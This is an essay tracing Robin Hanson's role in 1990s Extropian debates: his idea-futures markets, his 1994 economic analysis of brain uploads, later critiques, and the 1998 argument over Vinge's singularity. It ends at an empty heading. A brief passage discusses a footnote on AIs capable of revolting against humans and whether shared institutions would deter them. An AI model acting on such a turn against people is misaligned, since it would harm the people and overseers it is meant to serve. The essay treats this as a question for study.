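# Robin Hanson in the 1990s Extropian Debates on AI and Uploads

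## Who were the Extropians, and what was Hanson's place among them?

Robin Hanson is an American economist at George Mason University who spent about nine years researching artificial intelligence (AI) before turning to economics. In the 1990s he argued about the future of minds and machines with the Extropians, a largely libertarian circle of technological optimists who gathered around the magazine *Extropy* and its mailing list. His 1994 paper in the magazine worked out what would happen to wages and population if engineers learned to copy human brains into computers before they learned to write intelligent software. In 1998 he organised a discussion of the "singularity", a term the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used for the creation of superhuman intelligence and the unforeseeable change that would follow. That September he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenager who hoped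 to see an AI that could redesign itself, also argued about how fast such an AI would improve. They resumed the argument on a blog in 2008, and that debate became a book in 2013.

### The magazine, the institute and the list

The Extropians began with two friends, Max More and Tom Morrow. According to a 1995 Observer cover story on More, he studied at Oxford in the mid-1980s and became the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor for cryonic suspension, the freezing of a body after death in the hope of later revival. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and met Morrow there. They published the first issue of *Extropy* in August or September 1988, in 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement. By 1990 the circle had grown from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, and More and Morrow had founded the Extropy Institute,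 with the futurist FM-2030 as its third founding member. *The Subculture*, a chapter from a book draft, describes a private handshake that ended with both arms flung at the sky, and members who followed the founders in taking new names.

The mailing list opened in 1991. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, called it the institute's most popular service. He defined extropy there as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for growth, a deliberate opposite to entropy. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), the fullest statement of what members believed, lists five commitments: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order means order that grows out of voluntary dealings among many people, with the free market as the model. On that basis, More opposed central control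 by experts or governments. His reading list included Ayn Rand and the anarchist economist David Friedman alongside books on molecular machines and robot minds.

Members applied these politics to the list itself. Newstrom (1999), in *Improving the list*, recalled a plan to run it under "privately produced law", with no one in charge. Each subscriber would join a group with its own rules and take complaints about other posters to that group, which would negotiate with the other poster's group. By his account, the scheme broke down when he announced a group of his own and the institute would not set it up. By 1997 the list's rules were more ordinary. *Remember The Faqs*, a posting of those rules, forbade insults and called for subject prefixes such as "PHIL:" and "SCI:". The list administrator judged quarrels, and a separate adjudicator heard appeals. When an argument stalled, a member might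 also challenge an opponent to a bet, though not everyone thought this settled much.

Traffic on the list was uneven. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics*, forwarded a count of 24 messages from 21 people for the days around the end of May 1994, and joked that the list had gone quiet since Tim May, one of its busiest writers, left.

### What survives of the early list

*List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (1998), a notice to subscribers, described an early period in which only institute members and other paying subscribers could take part on the list, and most of them already knew one another. The fee ended around 1995. In *Is there an archive for the extropians?*, More (1996) told a newcomer that August that no archive existed for the first five years and that the current one had started a couple of weeks before. Freeman (1996) explained in *History/archive of list* that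 nobody could publish the old messages without asking a great many people, because a reader needed the writer's permission to forward a post. He judged the content of those messages "essentially lost".

That was a little too pessimistic. Three years later, in *Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) learned that the early posts had gone unarchived and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More replied that he should relax, since he himself had practically everything from 1991 or 1992 onwards and believed that at least a couple of others did too. More's collection was private, but some early posts are on the web. One example is the *Extropians Digest* (1993) for 27 July, whose topics include the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, an argument that a program could follow rules for conversation without understanding a word.

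The continuous public record therefore starts in July 1996. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a recent search tool, first covered about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, and later added the successor list. Print fills part of the earlier gap. Deku-shrub, a pseudonymous contributor to the web forum LessWrong, has assembled most issues of the magazine from 1988 to 1996. Hanson's disputes of 1998 thus survive almost word for word, but readers have to infer the conversations behind his 1994 paper from the paper and a few other printed pieces.

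### Hanson before 1998

Hanson came to the circle from physics and computing. He earned master's degrees in physics and in the philosophy of science at Chicago in 1984. His curriculum vitae then lists five years of machine-learning research at Lockheed's AI centre and four years of work on Bayesian statistics at NASA's Ames Research Center. At Ames he co-wrote papers on Bayesian classification, which uses probabilities to find natural groupings in data. From 1988 to 1991 he also advised Xanadu, a company trying to build a system of linked documents before the World Wide Web existed.

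Hanson left AI because he had been designing new institutions in his spare time, for health care and law enforcement among other things, and felt that nobody with power would listen to him without contacts or credentials. In 1993 he entered the California Institute of Technology to study social science. He finished the doctorate in 1997 or 1998 (his own pages differ) and held a fellowship in health policy at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1997 to 1999. During the singularity debates he was a newly trained social scientist of about 39, older than many of his opponents, and he remembered from his work as a programmer how slowly AI had advanced. In the 1994 paper he based his guess that AI would prove very hard on an "impression from 9 years of A.I. research", and granted that many researchers disagreed.

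Hanson wrote on his home page that he had taken part in the Extropians mailing list since 1991 and especially enjoyed the posts of the programmer Hal Finney, but that he would not sign on to "Extropianism" or any other "ism". He did sign up for cryonics with Alcor, which he estimated gave him a better than 5% chance of living for thousands of subjective years. He described his style as critical, saying that he beat hard on new ideas, sought out critics and kept only the ideas that survived.

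### Idea futures

Hanson's best-known proposal of these years concerned how people argue. Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*, the catalogue entry for a prize he won in 1995, traces it to 1988, when he began to doubt the vision behind Xanadu. The project's supporters hoped that better links between texts and criticism of them would improve public debate, but Hanson came to think that the problem was incentives.

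In *Idea Futures*, published in the Extropians' magazine in Winter 1992 (volume 3, number 2), Hanson argued that journalists, professors and officials gain more from sounding confident and fashionable than from being right, and that people who are right too early seldom profit by it. He thought a market could reverse this. *Idea Futures Publications*, his own list of papers on the subject, places the article in issue 8 and describes it as a shortened version of a text from March 1989.

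The mechanism starts from a coupon that pays one dollar if a stated claim comes true, such as Hanson's example of a person landing on Mars by 2020. If such coupons trade at 23 cents, the traders as a group put the chance at about 23%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy, which raises the price, and anyone who thinks it is lower has a reason to sell. A bank issues the coupons in pairs, one paying if the claim is true and the other if it is false, and charges a dollar for each pair. Exactly one will pay, so the bank carries no risk. The pairing also keeps the odds consistent, because if the two coupons together cost less than a dollar on the market, a trader can buy both, redeem them at the bank for a dollar and keep the difference.

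Few people would trade on an obscure scientific question, so Hanson added an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to buy or sell. Its price is 1/(1 + e^(i/k)), where i is the number of coupons traders have sold to it minus the number they have bought, and k sets how slowly the price moves. The price starts at 50 cents and, with k at 10, falls to about 27 cents after ten net sales. Whoever funds the program can lose only a limited sum, which subsidizes the information traders find.

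Each coupon also specifies its judges and a judging date. The judges' fee comes out of the coupons' value, which encourages traders to sell once the answer is clear, much as litigants settle out of court. If the stakes are too small to pay the judges, a lottery either enlarges the pot enough to cover the fee or makes the coupons worthless.

Hanson illustrated the scheme with an invented student, Pat, whose theory about neutrinos is dismissed by his professors. Pat opens a market at 30%, the odds fall to 1% after a famous expert publishes a refutation, and Pat makes a $700,000 profit when experiments support his theory. The story makes the scheme appealing but isn't evidence that it would work. Hanson could point to existing markets in corn, shares and horse races, but anti-gambling laws throughout the United States barred public bets on science between strangers, and British bookmakers preferred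 questions about Yetis and UFOs.

Hanson ended the article by appealing to *Extropy*'s readers as people who liked markets and thought experts had treated cryonics and uploading unfairly. In 1994 David McFadzean, who later ran the mailing list, showed the article to a discussion group in Calgary. Two of the group's members, Sean Morgan and Mark James, built a web version that used play money and announced it to the Extropians on 23 September. By April 1995 it had more than 600 players.

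As the proposal shows, Hanson wanted disputants to state their claims exactly enough for a stranger to judge, attach a date and a probability, and stand to lose something if wrong. He had noticed that merely offering a bet made people more careful about what they were claiming. In 1998 he made a related complaint in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, writing that thousands of conversations about the singularity had ranged too widely to examine it properly.

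The method fits some questions about AI much better than others. The article opens with several that Extropians cared about, including when AIs would compete for human jobs, which a market could price. But Hanson also listed objections that he left for longer papers. One was that scientific questions resolve too slowly, and another was the puzzle of a bet that nuclear war will destroy 90% of the world by 2020. The winner of such a bet, or of one on a catastrophe caused by machines, would have little hope of collecting.

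### The ideas already in the air

Hanson analysed futures that others had imagined, including one with uploads. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he described an upload as a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. To make one, engineers would have to learn how each small unit of the brain, such as a cell or a synapse, changes in response to its neighbours. They would then record the state and connections of every unit in one real brain and run the whole model on a computer. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the program's language can do without understanding how it works.

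The roboticist Hans Moravec had vividly described uploading in *Mind Children* (1988), where a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer. In a 1989 report, Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer then at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, examined whether technology soon to come could be used to analyse the structure of a whole brain. Hanson cited the report to support the view that such analysis would be feasible in the near term.

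At the time, nanotechnology meant machines that build things by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and treated it technically in *Nanosystems* (1992). If such machines could also copy themselves, manufacturing and weapons might both become extremely cheap very quickly. People disagreed about how quickly, and in 1994 *Extropy* printed an e-mail debate on the question, one of the few early exchanges to survive. According to the summary in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, Hanson doubted that the transition would be as sudden as Drexler feared, and he disliked the idea of tiny robots built to police everyone. He was already resisting the view that one technology would suddenly transform the world, four years before his argument with Yudkowsky.

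The third, older idea came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His argument gives a reason to expect each machine to improve on the last, but no reason to expect the improvements to be large or quick.

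In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He allowed for several routes: computers that wake up, large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He held that our old models of the world would fail beyond that point, the Singularity. More's *Principles* used the term more loosely, for a time of change so fast that nobody now could see past it, and attributed the belief only to "some of us".

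Hanson's uploads fit poorly with this. Because they would be human minds in new hardware, he thought one could learn a fair amount about them from ordinary economics.

### The people Hanson was talking to

The acknowledgments of the 1994 paper are the best surviving evidence of who Hanson's associates were. The people he thanked for commenting on drafts included Finney, Moravec, More, Vinge and Nick Szabo, a computer scientist interested in contracts that software could enforce. He also thanked Merkle, May and the Xanadu programmer Mark Miller for earlier discussions. May was a former Intel physicist and a founder of the cypherpunks, who wanted to protect privacy with strong encryption. Hanson added that many of the conversations took place on the Extropians list.

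Several of the same people wrote for the magazine. Neural's *Extropy n.2*, an archive entry for a 1993 issue, lists Moravec on minds in cyberspace, Finney on electronic cash and an interview with Miller. So before his argument was printed, Hanson had tried it on Moravec and Vinge, two of the thinkers whose ideas it most closely concerned, though what they told him is unknown.

By 1998 the list was open to anyone and the participants had changed. That year Hanson invited several people to comment on Vinge, including Good, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish student of computational neuroscience who later became a leading researcher on brain emulation and one of Hanson's co-authors.

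## What did Hanson expect if uploads came before AI?

Hanson based the 1994 paper on a guess that uploads would arrive before AI. Computers keep getting cheaper, so engineers will eventually have machines roughly as powerful as a human brain. Hanson thought they might still not know how to program one to think, because designing a mind could be among the hardest tasks people ever attempt. Copying a mind might be easier, since engineers could move a brain to a computer without understanding how the whole brain worked, much as they can move a program to a new machine.

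Hanson thought the order mattered because it would affect the value of human labour. A person with loyal human-level AIs would hardly need to work, like someone who owned a hundred slaves as skilled as themselves. Without such AIs, human minds would remain scarce and valuable however good their tools became, so the first uploads able to do jobs would be worth a great deal to investors. These uploads would not need good bodies, since crude eyes and fingers are enough for writing novels or doing mathematics. Hanson expected the change to begin abruptly, on the day this money started to flow.

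### Small, fast bodies

An upload can run faster than a brain if someone pays for a faster computer, but a fast mind in a full-sized body would find its limbs sluggish. Hanson proposed shrinking the body in proportion, because small limbs can swing back and forth more quickly than large ones.

He assumed that running a brain at its normal speed takes 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. With the molecular computers Drexler had described, a human-shaped body about 7 mm tall could hold a brain that ran about 260 times faster than ours and used about 16 watts. That height is 1.8 metres, the height of a person, divided by 260. Under an artificial sun sped up to match, a day and a night would last about five and a half minutes.

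Hanson suggested that billions of these uploads could live in one high-rise, given enough power and cooling. At 16 watts each, a billion of them would draw 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of 16 large power stations, and all of it would turn into heat inside the building. He noted that the uploads would glow in air and might prefer to live under water. These figures assume computers that nobody had built, but the wage argument requires only that uploads be cheap to copy.

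### Why wages fall

Hanson's main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She has no strong feelings about having copies of herself, and someone offers to pay for one. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, while the copy would start without them. If she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, she may well agree. The copy could also start in debt, borrowing the price of its brain and body, as long as it expected to earn enough to pay the lender and live on the rest.

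Suppose, using invented numbers, that a brain and body cost $1,000,000, the lender charges 5% a year, and the copy pays only the interest. It owes $50,000 a year. If it needs another $20,000 to live, an extra copy is worth making whenever lawyers earn more than $70,000. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, so copying continues until the wage reaches $70,000. If hardware then halves in price, the interest drops to $25,000 and the break-even wage to $45,000. An equally good lawyer who could live on $10,000 would accept $35,000, and her copies would take over the market.

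Interest rates matter as much as hardware prices. At a 10% interest rate, the original wage floor would be $120,000. Hanson thought an economy of fast uploads might well have higher interest rates, which would slow the fall in wages unless hardware prices fell faster.

Even if most uploads refused to be copied, a few willing ones would be enough to push wages down, as long as there were too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. Hanson concluded that copies of one person would make up a large share of all contract lawyers, and that many existing lawyers would lose their jobs even as the profession grew.

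Hanson listed several things that would slow this down. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. People learn most jobs by working beside others, who at first would be humans running at human speed. A family of near-identical copies might also do badly in creative work. But a copy needs no childhood or schooling, so the upload population could grow as fast as factories could build hardware and borrowers could find the money.

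### What uploads would come to want

Hanson expected upload wages to keep falling, even though few people today who would make productive uploads would work for a bare living, because he expected the values of the upload population to change. Human values evolve slowly because generations are long and children only partly resemble their parents, but uploads could reproduce in moments and pass on their values almost perfectly. As wages fell, the population would fill with copies of the few capable people who still valued life when it was hard. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out such people, since they would be the most likely to repay.

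Hanson expected selection among uploads to favour, in the long run, whatever values brought a lineage the highest financial return. A lineage that copied itself recklessly would grow at first but then lose out to one that invested well, so he did not expect evolution to make uploads as poor as possible. Leisure would survive if it kept a lineage's members productive enough to be worth the investment, while pleasures that contributed nothing would disappear.

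Hanson also expected attitudes to death to change. If a copy took on a risky venture, ran out of money and lost its hardware, some uploads would see that as dying. Others would compare it to forgetting a party after drinking too much, because an earlier copy would live on. Hanson expected this view to spread. He thought children would become rare, because copying an experienced adult would cost less than raising a child.

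The argument is more convincing about how uploads would inherit values than about how those values would come to vary. Selection can act only on values that some upload already has, and Hanson accepted that later change would depend on how far values drift with age or under extreme conditions.

### Taxing uploads and living with them

Hanson expected voters to react badly to competition from "machine-people", but he argued against a ban. He expected wages to fall and total wealth, including company shares and land, to rise. A human with reasonably diversified investments, including some in firms that lent to uploads, could stop working and still grow richer. If politicians had to act, he wanted them to tax uploads and give the money to those who would otherwise lose. He added in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

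He also thought delaying uploads would make things worse. Computers would keep improving while politicians held uploading back, so copying would be cheap and fast from the start. Copies of the first few dozen uploads might then fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance. He therefore suggested that researchers help uploading along. He drew the opposite conclusion about nanotechnology, where a later start would probably make the change gentler because ordinary manufacturing would have had time to catch up.

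To reduce the danger of revolt, Hanson wanted uploads to live, trade and borrow through the same institutions as everyone else, and he warned against banishing them to space or treating them as property. He argued that short people don't rise up and kill all the tall people because they live among them, count some of them as friends and would have to wonder which group would be attacked next. Violence is more common, he said, between peoples who live apart and between masters and slaves. In a footnote, he extended the point to AIs "capable of wanting to revolt".

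This one-sentence footnote is Hanson's earliest statement here on conflict with AI. The argument is easier to accept for uploads, which would begin with human feelings and human friends. An AI might have neither, so the case for peace would depend entirely on how much it would lose if shared laws broke down. The comparison with short and tall people is also limited, since neither group is thousands of times faster than the other or able to multiply at will.

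### The argument with James Hughes

The bioethicist James Hughes attacked the paper in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, calling its future a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson answered on a mailing list in 2006, and the exchange appeared the next year as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Hughes complained that Hanson had described mass unemployment and very low wages and then treated redistribution as a grudging concession to voters. Hanson replied that economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case because it is the easiest to analyse, and that he had been forecasting this future rather than recommending it.

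The 1994 text only partly supports that defence. Most of it is forecast, but Hanson also wrote that the scenario excited him, and he urged readers to speed up the technology. Hughes was right to find advice in the text, but he also attributed views to Hanson that aren't there, such as a small elite of uploads ruling over the rest.

Hughes and Hanson's main disagreement of substance was over population control. Hughes thought only people who already exist have rights, so a government could properly limit copying to keep wages decent. Hanson leaned towards counting people who might exist, and thought creating a life worth living was a good act. He also doubted limits would work. In his example, the hardware for an upload costs $1 a year and the law sets the wage at $100. A business with 10,000 workers would cost $1,000,000 a year to run legally. Its owner could secretly run 10,000 copies of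 himself instead for $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and none of the copies would complain. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every capable computer in the world. Hughes agreed that this would take global government, but pointed out that better technology could make enforcement cheaper too.

They also argued about who would count as poor. Hughes wanted to redistribute money from rich to poor, whatever kind of beings they were. Hanson asked whether a million copies of one person, each with almost nothing, were a million paupers or one very rich family. Hughes admitted that this was a serious problem and suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

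Hughes's best point was that humans would grow rich only if they had investments, and many have none. Hanson later conceded this in an undated talk on *The Age of Em*, saying that people with nothing to sell except their labour would starve unless they had insurance or some sharing arrangement in place beforehand. He added that some past societies had made such arrangements and others had not.

### From the paper to *The Age of Em*

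Hanson wrote the paper over the Christmas break of 1993, halfway through his first year as an economics graduate student. He explained in the 2007 exchange that futurists usually knew more about physics or biology than about social science, and that he had wanted to correct this with some simple economics. He still considered cheap brain models the most important future scenario that anyone could analyse. A few years after the paper he tried formal modelling, but economists showed little interest and colleagues told him it would hurt his career. By 2007 he had tenure. He returned to the subject at length in a talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson 2012), and then in a book, *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016).

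The book keeps the paper's basic scenario, in which engineers copy brains they don't understand, the copies multiply, wages fall towards the cost of hardware, and selection favours hard workers who don't mind ending. Ordinary humans live on their investments. Hanson now calls uploads "ems" and puts numbers on changes for which the paper gave only a direction. Once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person.

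In Hanson's scenario, the typical em runs about 1,000 times faster than a human. A body suited to that speed would be about a millimetre tall, but most ems don't need a body. In 1994 Hanson expected many uploads to stay in close touch with the physical world, because handling objects would remain a large part of useful work. By his 2012 talk, he estimated that physical work would make up perhaps 20% of the total and expected the rest to be done in virtual offices.

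He also worked out new uses for short-lived copies. In one example from the talk, a plumber makes a thousand copies of himself each day. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor remembers a life of leisure, although he and his copies spend more than 99% of their combined hours working.

The largest addition is a timetable. Hanson estimated from past economic growth that the em economy would double every month or so and that the whole era would last only a year or two in calendar time. In the paper, he had said only that the upload era might feel long to fast uploads and would end when people built human-level AI or learned to redesign minds. He was modest about the newer analysis as a whole, expecting it to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his assumptions held, and for at least 10% regardless.

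A reviewer in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* doubted that copies would accept being ended, since each would be a complete human mind with its own identity. Hanson's answer in the undated talk was that ems would come to see an ending as forgotten time because a competitive economy selects for that attitude, whether or not it is philosophically correct. This explains why reluctant copies would become rare, but leaves open whether the willing ones are making a mistake.

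### Scott Alexander's objections

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, admired the book and accepted most of its economics. His first objection was that competition would go further than Hanson expected. If engineers could adjust an em's mind, he thought, employers would want workers permanently on a simulated stimulant so that their attention never drifted. Someone would also learn to control the part of the brain that produces reward. Workers might then never think about anything except their current task, or want to. Alexander saw little difference between such an economy and one run by machines that aren't conscious.

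In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that this underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. He argued that workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and people who attend only to the immediate task lose out to those who build relationships. He also observed that Alexander wrote long essays on top of a demanding job, which made him the kind of person an em economy would copy unchanged. The reply works for the early em era, when nobody understands minds well enough to rebuild them, but Hanson offered no assurances about the longer term.

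Alexander also objected to the premise that uploads would come before AI. He accused Hanson of rejecting large surveys of AI researchers in favour of informal chats with a few, and then accepting the word of some enthusiastic futurists that brain emulation was about a century away. He added that engineers have usually built a working machine before they understood the biology, as with the first aeroplanes, which did not flap their wings. He also pointed out that researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode, a worm with a few hundred neurons, while AI programs had long been beating chess grandmasters. Hanson did not address these points in his reply, saying only that he claimed less expertise on how likely the scenario was than on what would happen in it.

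### Which is coming first?

Hanson based his belief that AI was far off on what researchers told him about progress in their own areas. In the 2012 blog post *AI Progress Estimate*, he reported that a few researchers with twenty years' experience thought their areas had come about 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in that time, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years. He estimated that emulation would take about a century, so it would probably come first. In *The Age of Em*, he assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrived.

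The method's results depend heavily on who answers. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, calculated that Hanson's informal survey implied a wait of 372 years for human-level AI. The same calculation on a larger survey from 2016 gave 36 years, or 142 when the group counted only researchers with at least twenty years in their subfield. In the larger survey, 67% of respondents said progress was accelerating, compared with 44% in Hanson's. If progress does accelerate, assuming a constant rate based on the past will give too late a date for human-level AI.

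Hanson also took other routes to AI seriously. In a research proposal published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he offered to spend three years studying a world in which AI grew out of a fairly steady accumulation of software. But he later told AI Impacts that he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several.

Events since then have counted against Hanson's expectation that AI would still be less than halfway to human level about a century from now. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reviews evidence that includes a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and signs that AI is starting to help build its successors. The programme also covers AI's continuing trouble with running a business and four reasons why human-level AI could still be a long way off.

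Brain emulation has moved more slowly. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, with about 139,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and some 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and nobody is close to emulating one. Besides a map, Hanson's method would also require the internal state of each unit and a good model of how it responds to its neighbours. Simplified simulations built on the fly map can predict which neurons take part in feeding, but they are far from being a copy of a particular fly.

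AI therefore looks much more likely to come first. That weakens the parts of the scenario that depend on workers with human minds, such as the clans, the friendships and the reasons for expecting uploads to respect human institutions. It weakens the wage argument less. In the 2012 talk, Hanson distinguished the effects of emulation from the effects of any machine that can do most human jobs and be manufactured quickly. He put falling wages and very fast growth in the second group. In the 1994 paper, he advised readers to own shares and land and not to rely on a salary, and in a footnote he gave the same advice in case AI arrives before uploads.

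## Why did Hanson doubt Vinge's singularity?

Hanson could analyse uploads as a definite technology. The singularity was harder to define, because the people who expected it disagreed about what it was and why it would come. In 1998 he tried to fix this by getting everyone to examine Vinge's version. He asked 34 people for comments, and 13 of them, counting himself, sent one. Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, set a limit of 1,500 words and invited the whole list to join in afterwards. Vinge answered the comments one by one, and the open debate ran from 6 to 20 September.

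Hanson had also invited the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Drexler and Moravec, but none of them commented. Most commenters were science-fiction writers, Extropians or young researchers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Eight of the comments, including Hanson's, reappeared in the 2013 anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*.

### Would smarter minds speed up progress?

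Vinge expected superhuman minds to build still smarter minds, each faster than the last. Hanson thought many readers pictured an engineer who repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter. If the task never gets harder, each round takes about 1% less time than the one before. If the first round takes a month, infinitely many rounds would fit into 101 months, and the engineer's intelligence would become infinite. But if each round is also 1% harder than the last, every round takes a month, and the engineer improves at a steady 1% a month. If each round is 2% harder, progress slows.

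Hanson expected improving intelligence to get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and later years of study add less. Factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without speeding up. Computers had made engineers far more capable, yet chips kept improving at the same pace because they were becoming harder to design. But the basic design of the human brain stayed fixed in all these cases, so they are weaker evidence about a mind that can change its own design.

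His second point was that a gain in intelligence makes some kinds of work cheaper, which raises economic output once. For example, if smarter machines raise an economy's output from 100 to 120 and it keeps growing 3% a year, output reaches about 161 after ten years, instead of 134 without the machines. People are richer, but the economy still takes about 23 years to double, and the jump was worth only about six years of ordinary growth.

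An explosion would require the jumps to keep coming at a faster and faster pace. The second point therefore depends on the first, since only rising difficulty would stop smarter machines from producing the next jump. Hanson granted that growth might speed up as the world economy got larger. But he argued that this had been happening for millennia and was no reason to expect anything beyond the historical trend.

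Max More reached a similar view in his comment and predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought the need for money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies would hold a superintelligence back.

### Could people understand superhuman minds?

Vinge had compared humans facing their successors to goldfish facing humans, and called the future beyond the singularity "completely unknowable". Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly about anything. He argued that humans have a language that can express almost any idea, so a stronger mind could explain itself to us, given enough time and detail. An explanation might be too complicated for one person, but groups already manage systems that no single member understands. Hanson allowed that understanding the most successful new minds might require new concepts, but he saw no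 reason why people couldn't learn them.

He also disliked how people used the word "unknowable" to discourage discussion. Some of Vinge's fans scolded anyone who tried to analyse the world after the singularity, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke them.

Finney took a middle position. Butterflies avoid humans as they avoid other large animals, and cockroaches do well in our houses, though neither has any idea what we are. Similarly, people might predict a few simple things about superhuman minds and miss nearly everything else. Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning about selection might supply some of those predictions. A few such predictions would be enough for an economist, who can often predict wages without knowing what workers think. But reasoning about selection works best where many minds compete. Bostrom also said this in his comment, and he suspected there might not be many such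 minds.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He had come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with vast unconscious machinery giving it extraordinarily good intuition. He still suspected that such minds would be unknowable, but he was ready to defend only the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He said that he too enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the takeoff was soft.

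### The debate on the list

In *Singularity*, a post of 7 September, Hanson (1998) accepted the milder wording and made timing the central issue. Most people would agree that our descendants might become very strange over a billion years, but Vinge thought this would likely happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI, which he expected within decades.

Vinge argued that natural selection tests designs by trying them out in the world, while humans can imagine the results first and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. By analogy, he thought, computers running simulations faster than brains do should bring another leap. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the processors involved. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and that computers had sped up enormously over the past century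 with little effect on the rate of progress.

Finney replied that many things affect progress, and that computers might still be too small a part of the world's thinking to matter. He suggested adding up all the computing power on Earth, human and artificial. On the trends of the time, machines would make up most of the total within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as ours, and their power grew to thousands or millions of times humanity's, the ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor.

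Hanson called this plausible. But he said that even if computers dominated the economy and kept improving at their usual pace, the economy would double about every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. That would still be growth of about 41% a year, when the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. Finney also wondered whether laboratories would produce ideas faster than society could absorb them, and Hanson answered that laboratories always had.

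On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message in which Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, ranked the possibilities from most to least likely:

1. A very hard takeoff from computing spread across many small, connected devices.
2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software.
3. Technology that amplifies human intelligence, tied with "Metaman", a gradual merging of people and machines into a global superorganism.

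Vinge took the second possibility seriously. In his replies to the comments, he had imagined a rule that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under that rule, each thousandfold increase in computer power would add only a fixed amount to what programs could do.

Hanson answered the same day, "O.K. Uncle." He said he had been wrong to think Vinge's concept was specific enough for a focused debate. As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would follow superhuman minds, and wouldn't defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. This was a little harsh, since Vinge had given a reason for expecting speed, though Vinge had not answered Hanson's two problems with it. Hanson's format had also excluded other arguments. He had declined to discuss Bostrom's view that nanotechnology and superintelligence would each soon lead to the other, because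 he believed Vinge rejected the upload scenario it included, but Vinge then said he had not rejected it.

Hanson compared Vinge to Drexler. Hanson said Drexler privately held dramatic opinions about how soon nanotechnology would come and how fast the world would then change, but had never, to Hanson's knowledge, defended them in public.

### Cheap manufacturing

Hanson had already argued with the list about nanotechnology. In *The Singularity and Nanotechnology* (1996), he asked people to stop saying that goods would be practically free and to say which prices would fall relative to which others. Dan Clemmensen, another member, replied that a universal assembler could build whatever tools it needed, so making almost anything locally would cost less than transporting it from a factory.

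Hanson answered that, as far as he recalled, physical production, including the labour to run it, took only about 15% of American output. The rest went on work such as inventing products, retooling factories and marketing. If production became free and nothing else changed, the same resources could supply only about 18% more goods. Clemmensen also expected assemblers to help design better assemblers. Hanson agreed there would be feedback, but said this only meant change would happen at some speed. He argued that nanotechnology would be very hard to design, and that designing and testing take time.

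Rich Artym objected that the factories would become cheap too, because assemblers could copy themselves. Hanson dismissed this and Artym's other points as "baldface claims" and ended the conversation. Artym deserved a better answer, because Hanson's 15% came from an economy with expensive factories. Hanson could have pointed to software, which cost almost nothing to copy in 1996 even though companies still spent heavily on writing and selling it.

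Hanson later separated the possible meanings of nanotechnology more carefully. In *Social Implications of Nanotech*, Hanson (2003) distinguished the assumption of cheap atomic precision, which would bring smaller computers and medical devices that float in the blood, from the further assumption that general-purpose factories would displace most specialised ones.

### Could a small group get far ahead?

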